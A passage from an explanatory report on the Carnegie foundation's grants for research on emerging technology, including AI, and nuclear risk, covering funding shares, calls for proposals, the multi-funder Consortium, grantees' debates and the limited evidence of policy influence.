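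The grant's 24 months ended in September 2026, and no published menu of measures is known. Two related SIPRI publications are easy to mistake for it. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) is about governance and has no confirmed link to the grant. *Addressing Multidomain Nuclear Escalation Risk* (Wan, 2026) is about how operations on land, at sea, in space and in cyberspace could combine to cause escalation. Another funder supported that paper, as the Global Challenges Foundation's *Addressing multidomain nuclear escalation risk* shows.

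### Talks, safeguards and training

Some of the money pays for contact between experts. Tax data for 2023 list $100,000 to the Center for a New American Security for Track II dialogues among nuclear-armed states. Participants usually keep such talks private, so a lack of publications wouldn't mean they achieved nothing. The Institute for Security and Technology received support in 2021 for a project on technological change, but no known results are credited to that grant.

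The foundation funded Firebreaks, the Arms Control Association's $500,000 project, because it found earlier recommendations vague. That criticism applies more to SIPRI's calls for awareness and openness than to its proposals on sensors and testing. The European Leadership Network, a partner in the project, says the team will deliver a "comprehensive menu of specific options" for AI safety and security in nuclear operations.

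The grant runs until September 2027, and no menu from Firebreaks is known so far. The lead organisation, the Arms Control Association, has meanwhile published work on the subject, including *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, a set of remarks from July 2026, and *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, an editorial from September 2026. The association regularly covers emerging technology, so the timing alone does not show that either piece came from the grant.

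Two other 2025 winners received $500,000 each for work on broader subjects. Princeton University is examining what AI, quantum technology and space surveillance can do. This could help with disputes like the one over submarines, where the threat depends on physics as much as on software. Its researchers have expressed doubts about how much technology has changed so far. The Rhode Island School of Design is working on nuclear decisions in a crisis. Neither project had a known publication credited to its grant by December 2026.

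The Institute for Security and Technology's newer grant, $400,000 for the Andrew Carnegie AI-Nuclear Policy Accelerator, pays for training. Carnegie Corporation of New York's database entry, *Institute for Security and Technology, Inc*, says the training is needed because most nuclear experts in universities and civil society lack the technical knowledge to assess AI's effects. The programme is to take 25 to 30 mid-career specialists a year, which would make 50 to 60 over the grant's 24 months, at roughly $7,000 to $8,000 each. No results are known yet, and the best evidence would be what participants do after the course.

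### How much of the money is for AI?

Counting the grants that name AI as a subject gives these shares:

| Round or package | Grants counted | Amount | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | SIPRI, Australian National University | $850,000 | 27% |
| 2025 | Firebreaks | $500,000 | 16% |
| January 2026 | AI-Nuclear Policy Accelerator | $400,000 | 5% |

AI's share rose slightly between the 2017 and 2025 rounds when both are counted the same way. It went from 13% to 16% counting only projects wholly about AI, and from 27% to 31% counting the Australian and Princeton projects in full. The table seems to show a fall because the count is stricter in the later rows. The 2017 figure includes the Australian project, which covered sensors and data processing as well as AI, while the 2025 figure leaves out Princeton's similarly mixed project. The January 2026 package is too broad for a fair comparison.

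The 2025 and 2026 figures are lower bounds because the table leaves out AI spending by several projects that also study other technologies. The foundation doesn't publish how those projects divide their budgets. For 2017, the lower bound is the 13% that went to SIPRI, since the Australian team spent part of its grant on other things.

The rounds also exclude large single awards. The Federation of American Scientists' $1.15 million project on AI and nuclear command and the known payment for SIPRI's second study total about $1.44 million, compared with $1.75 million in the table.

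Projects that use AI as a tool, such as Search for Common Ground's $450,000 crisis simulator, should be counted separately from research on the dangers of AI. Including the simulator would double AI's share of the January 2026 package to about 10%.

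## Who chooses the projects, and has the work made a difference?

Carnegie Corporation ran the 2015 and 2017 rounds on its own. Each drew about 50 proposals, which panels of outside experts helped judge. Since 2025 the foundation has also chosen projects with other private funders, in a competition that drew nearly ten times as many applications. Applicants once needed a good research question and a way to reach policymakers, and now they also have to explain how their work will make nuclear war less likely.

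### What applicants have to show

Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Call for Proposals* (2016) set out the rules for the 2017 round. The foundation wanted a new question that mattered to policy, a sound research design, a team with a good record and a plan for reaching a specific audience. It gave special consideration to teams with diverse political views, and said it was open to proposals arguing that the threat from new technology was "inflated or misguided".

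Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Call for Proposals* (2025), issued that January, limited applications to organisations based in the United States. This would have ruled out King's College London, SIPRI and the Australian National University, all earlier winners, as lead applicants. Foreign groups could still join as partners, as the European Leadership Network did. The foundation said it would prefer organisations that were not already its grantees, but at least two of the seven winners, the Arms Control Association and the Federation of American Scientists, had other support from it that year. It awarded $3.21 million in total, although it had expected to award at most $2.5 million.

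The two most recent calls for proposals came from the Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers, the group of funders that Carnegie Corporation hosts. The group published both under Carnegie Corporation of New York's name, the *Call for Proposals* in June 2025 and the *Second Call for Proposals* in April 2026.

| Call | Largest grant | Who could apply | Main test |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | $500,000 over two years | Organisations in any country | A new question relevant to policy, with a plan for outreach |
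| January 2025 | $500,000 over two years | US organisations | A gap in knowledge, with practical recommendations encouraged |
| June 2025 (Consortium) | $750,000 over two years | Organisations and individuals in any country | An innovative approach and its likely effect on nuclear risk |
| April 2026 (Consortium) | $1 million over three years | Organisations and individuals in any country | A plausible link between the activities and lower risk |

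In the April 2026 call, applicants had to name the people they hoped to influence, describe their existing access to them and say which decisions or practices would change. The Consortium said it did not usually prioritise academic publishing without a plan for getting the results used, and it took the same approach to meetings, public awareness campaigns and training. These requirements went further than those of 2016, when Carnegie Corporation had already told applicants that outreach should go beyond publishing a report or book.

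The newer test should discourage projects that end with a report nobody uses, but it could also make sceptical research harder to fund. A study showing that a feared weapon doesn't work might reduce risk by calming an arms race, but researchers can't honestly promise that finding before they do the study. The test also relies on forecasts, and an applicant can give a convincing account of how a project will influence a government and still be wrong.

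The foundation has called itself the Andrew Carnegie Foundation since 9 June 2026, partly because it is not a corporation and does not give only in New York, according to *Carnegie Corporation of New York Changes Its Name* (Ford, 2026). Its grantmaking priorities and processes stayed the same (Andrew Carnegie Foundation, *Media Center*), but anyone searching for its recent grants will need both names.

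Under its new name, the foundation has asked for more evidence of results in the neighbouring field of peacebuilding. For these grants, Andrew Carnegie Foundation's *International Program Call for Proposals* (2026) excludes academic research and lists a clear assessment of what worked and what did not among the results a pilot project could aim for. The Consortium's April call has no equivalent for nuclear projects.

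### How the Consortium works

The Consortium began in April 2025 with pledges of up to $10.2 million over two years, including up to $4 million from Carnegie Corporation. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *New Philanthropic Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announced by Carnegie Corporation* (2025) lists Founders Pledge, Longview Philanthropy, PAX sapiens and an anonymous donor as the other original funders. The Global Challenges Foundation, a Swedish foundation, joined in early 2026 to help fund the second call, according to its *GCF joins Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers* (2026).

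The Consortium's members share applications but do not pool their money. Carnegie Corporation coordinates, while each funder keeps full control of its reviews and grant decisions, according to Open Nuclear Network's *PAX sapiens joins new philanthropic consortium to reduce nuclear risks*. All members read the short first-stage proposals, and the strongest applicants then write longer ones. Any member can fund a project under its own contract without the others' agreement. The Consortium said in its first call that outside experts would review the second-stage proposals, but in its second call it said only that they might.

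Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (2026) reports that the first call drew nearly 500 applications and produced 12 awards worth $5.44 million. About one application in 40 succeeded, compared with roughly one in eight in 2015 and one in six in 2017. The lower success rate doesn't prove that good projects went unfunded, because the call covered far more than technology and set no limit on applications per institution. Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund* provides better evidence, putting the value of the "promising proposals" at over $68 million. By that figure, the Consortium funded about 8% by value of the proposals it considered promising, although Longview is also seeking donors and has an interest in showing unmet need.

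Alongside the awards, the Consortium released a report on who applied, what they proposed and how the members chose. It planned to use the lessons to make the second call clearer and fairer.

Its totals are easy to mistake for Carnegie Corporation's own spending. The Atlantic Council, for example, won $680,000 for wargames about limited nuclear strikes, but only $385,000 came from Carnegie Corporation. The rest came from Longview and at least one other funder. The foundation's contributions to all the awards appear in Carnegie Corporation of New York's *$8.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Awarded by Carnegie Corporation* (2026):

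| Grantee | Subject | Total award | From Carnegie Corporation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic Council | Wargames on limited nuclear strikes | $680,000 | $385,000 |
| New America | Stopping escalation after a first nuclear use | $650,000 | $400,000 |
| Massachusetts Institute of Technology | Detecting nuclear warheads in orbit | $600,000 | $400,000 |
| University of Wisconsin–Madison | Modelling the effects of nuclear war | $491,000 | $300,000 |
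| Council on Strategic Risks | Talks on keeping nuclear weapons out of space | $487,000 | $350,000 |
| Verification Research, Training and Information Centre | Estimating the size of China's nuclear programme | $473,500 | $300,000 |
| Search for Common Ground | AI-based crisis simulator | $450,000 | $450,000 |
| Inter Mediate | Crisis channels between nuclear rivals | $440,000 | $400,000 |
| Perry World House | US-China competition and emerging technology | $385,000 | None listed |
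| Center for a New American Security | Russian opportunism during a second conflict | $317,500 | None listed |
| Foreign Policy Research Institute | Nuclear escalation in orbit | $275,000 | None listed |
| Carnegie Endowment | Relations between China and the West | $190,000 | None listed |

Carnegie Corporation's share of the Consortium's $5.44 million is $2.985 million, or 55%. Adding the Consortium's total to the foundation's own $8.2 million package would therefore count about $3 million twice.

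Founders Pledge says in its *GCR Fund Impact Report* (2025) that the funders joined forces because most promising projects cost more than any one of them could provide. The first round did little to solve this problem. The average award was about $453,000, almost the same as the $445,000 average for the technology grants that Carnegie Corporation made alone, and the largest was well below the $1.15 million Carnegie gave the Federation of American Scientists. The higher ceiling in the second call may allow bigger projects.

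The Consortium had not announced results from that call by early December 2026. It expected to announce them in "late fall/winter 2026", but a delay would not be unusual, since the first round's results came about four months late.

### Has new technology changed nuclear strategy?

Two of the foundation's grantees, Zia Mian and Alexander Glaser, who direct Princeton's programme on science and global security, see little evidence that the past decade's technology has significantly changed any nuclear-armed state's strategy. In Carnegie Corporation of New York's *How Are Modern Technologies Affecting Nuclear Risks?* (2025), a question-and-answer article with the 2025 winners, they said that states were mostly building newer versions of old weapons. They blamed talk of a revolution partly on over-promising and on corporate and military interests.

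Several other grantees sounded more worried. Kingston Reif of RAND said that advanced missile defences could threaten a state's ability to retaliate, and that AI could make nuclear forces harder to hide. Eliana Johns and Mackenzie Knight-Boyle of the Federation of American Scientists pointed to quantum sensors that might one day locate submarines and mobile missiles. But the foundation asked grantees different questions, and only Mian and Glaser of Princeton answered the one about the last ten years. Reif, Johns and Knight-Boyle described possible future effects of technology, which Mian and Glaser did not rule out.

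Daniel Kroth of the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab offered a more direct challenge, arguing that leaders respond to how they perceive a technology, which depends on their experience and professional culture as well as on the facts. A state might build more missiles because it fears a sensor that doesn't work. Mian and Glaser's evidence still counts against this, because widespread fear of a new technology should eventually affect strategy too. The closest thing to a counterexample is Russia's 2024 nuclear doctrine, which mentions drones, but it is debatable whether one item in a doctrine is a significant change of strategy.

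General Anthony Cotton, commander of US Strategic Command, which operates the country's nuclear forces, told a Senate committee in 2025 that it was building AI into nuclear command and control to "accelerate human decision-making". This is compatible with Mian and Glaser's argument, because a military can change its tools without changing its strategy, but it shows why strategy is too narrow a measure of risk. If software wrongly reported an incoming attack, the danger would be greatest under launch on warning, a policy that has existed for decades.

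Tom Weis of the Rhode Island School of Design and Alice Saltini of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies explained why such errors would be hard to prevent. The newest AI models can do well on standard tests and still fail in conditions unlike those they were trained on, and methods for checking them are immature. Their argument is about how AI would behave once installed, so it holds even if Mian and Glaser are right about strategy.

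Matthew Kroenig of the Atlantic Council has questioned the premise on different grounds. He argues that the danger depends on which states gain a technology, and that a new weapon is more dangerous if held by a state that wants to overturn the existing order than by one that wants to preserve it. The subject of the council's 2017 grant closely matches this argument, but that does not establish that the grant funded it.

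Kroenig usefully corrects research that treats technology as dangerous regardless of who owns it, but his argument applies better to deliberate aggression than to accidents. In the entanglement scenarios, even a state with defensive aims can frighten a nuclear rival. States also disagree about who is defending the existing order, so Beijing may feel threatened by a weapon that Washington considers stabilising.

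James McKeon, the programme officer for the 2025 round, called disagreement among the grantees "a good thing". The disagreement is also some evidence that the foundation does not choose researchers based on how alarmed they are.

### Is there evidence of influence?

The best-documented effect is contact with officials, such as the diplomats who took part in SIPRI's 2025 workshop in Stockholm. Their attendance shows that the research reached people close to government, but not that any of them later gave different advice.

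Within five years of SIPRI's 2020 recommendations, most nuclear-armed states had declared that they intended to keep human control over nuclear weapons. This timing is consistent with SIPRI having influenced them, but governments had their own reasons. The United States, for example, had decided against automatic retaliation long before the grants. Showing that SIPRI made a difference would require an official document that draws on its work, or an account from someone who took part in the decision.

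Timing can also make a project look like a failure when it may not have been one. The United States adopted its 2018 nuclear policy, which increased the danger of entanglement, while the Carnegie Endowment was using the foundation's money to study that danger. The policy might have been the same or worse without the project.

Alexandra Toma, a specialist in peace and security philanthropy, explains in *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy* (2022) that proof of influence is rare because policy changes slowly and few politicians will say on the record what persuaded them. She nevertheless credits nuclear experts with a strong record, citing the Nuclear Security Summits, the Iran nuclear deal and New START, the US-Russian arms treaty that has since expired. By her own reasoning, these cases show that policy changed alongside advocacy, but it is harder to establish that advocacy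 caused the change. None of them concerned AI or the other technologies in Carnegie Corporation's competitions.

Secrecy also makes the grants' effect hard to judge. If Strategic Command adopted one of the safeguards SIPRI proposed, it might never say so. McKeon has said that much of the information about AI in US nuclear systems is inaccessible. The lack of public evidence is therefore weak evidence that the grants had no effect.

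The foundation has not given a clear public measure of success. McKeon told Axios in 2025 that every day without nuclear use could count as a success, but added that the foundation wanted to be more specific. Every day since 1945 would meet that standard regardless of what the foundation funded, so it can't show whether the grants made a difference. He then said success "means long-term investment", which describes what funders contribute, not what their grants achieve.

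No outside evaluation of the technology grants appears to be public. Such a study is feasible. Toma links to a final evaluation of the Hewlett Foundation's nuclear programme, which was run by another large US funder. An evaluator could start with the 2015 and 2017 projects, which have had years to produce results, and ask officials which findings they used. Comparing winners with applicants who narrowly missed out would also help show what the researchers might have done without the money.

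### Does the field depend on too few funders?

The MacArthur Foundation, once one of the largest nuclear funders, announced in 2021 that it would leave the field. According to MacArthur, it had previously run a competition with Carnegie Corporation that funded 11 organisations. Toma estimated that private philanthropy gave about $47 million a year to nuclear issues, including about $15 million from MacArthur. Longview planned to give around $10 million a year, so she expected a gap of about $5 million once MacArthur's last grants ended after 2023.

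The Consortium alone has probably not filled that gap. Its $10.2 million over two years is $5.1 million a year, almost exactly the size of the gap, but not all of it was new money. Up to $4 million came from Carnegie Corporation, an established funder. The other members pledged at most $6.2 million, or $3.1 million a year, and they include Longview, which was already in Toma's estimate. Toma's projection may be out of date, however, and no newer total on the same basis is available.

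Unofficial talks involving the United States receive only $1 million to $4 million a year from all philanthropy, according to Founders Pledge, which is one of the largest funders of such talks and raises money for them. If a single donor left, a large part of this work could end.

Toma thought the kind of money mattered as much as the amount. MacArthur gave large, flexible grants over several years, which let organisations take risks and keep their staff. The Consortium funds defined projects and, in its second call, capped the share for overheads at 15%. Carnegie Corporation still gives some general support, but in 2025 it made its last core grant to the Nuclear Threat Initiative. Toma is not a neutral observer, because her paper received money from a philanthropic fund and urges donors to give more. However, her argument about flexible money doesn't depend on the size of the funding gap.

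She also criticised nuclear philanthropy for neglecting political power. Governments make nuclear policy, but foundations mostly pay for research and analysis, partly because US donors can't deduct gifts for lobbying from their taxes. The Consortium has moved a little towards her position. In 2026 it encouraged proposals to turn technical analysis into political strategies and to educate legislators quickly when a decision is near.

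Having more funders does not always make the choice of projects more independent. Carl Robichaud, who led Carnegie Corporation's nuclear grantmaking for more than a decade, now runs Longview's nuclear programme, and Longview supported ten of the Consortium's first 12 awards. However, four of those awards went ahead without money from Carnegie Corporation, so an applicant it turns down can still find support elsewhere.

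Kjølv Egeland and Benoît Pelopidas, two scholars of nuclear politics, have raised a broader concern about donors' influence over nuclear policy research. Their criticism applies most strongly to governments and arms companies, which have a direct stake in what researchers say about nuclear weapons. Carnegie Corporation does not sell weapons, but it decides which research questions to fund. Researchers who need grants may describe their work as studies of emerging technology and may avoid conclusions that would make further grants seem unnecessary.

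Three months after the foundation published Mian and Glaser's doubts, it announced the largest grant in its January 2026 package, $800,000 for nuclear research at their university, Princeton. This is evidence that the foundation does not punish established grantees for dissent. A newer group with no other source of income might still be more cautious, and the record of successful grants doesn't include ideas that applicants decided not to propose.
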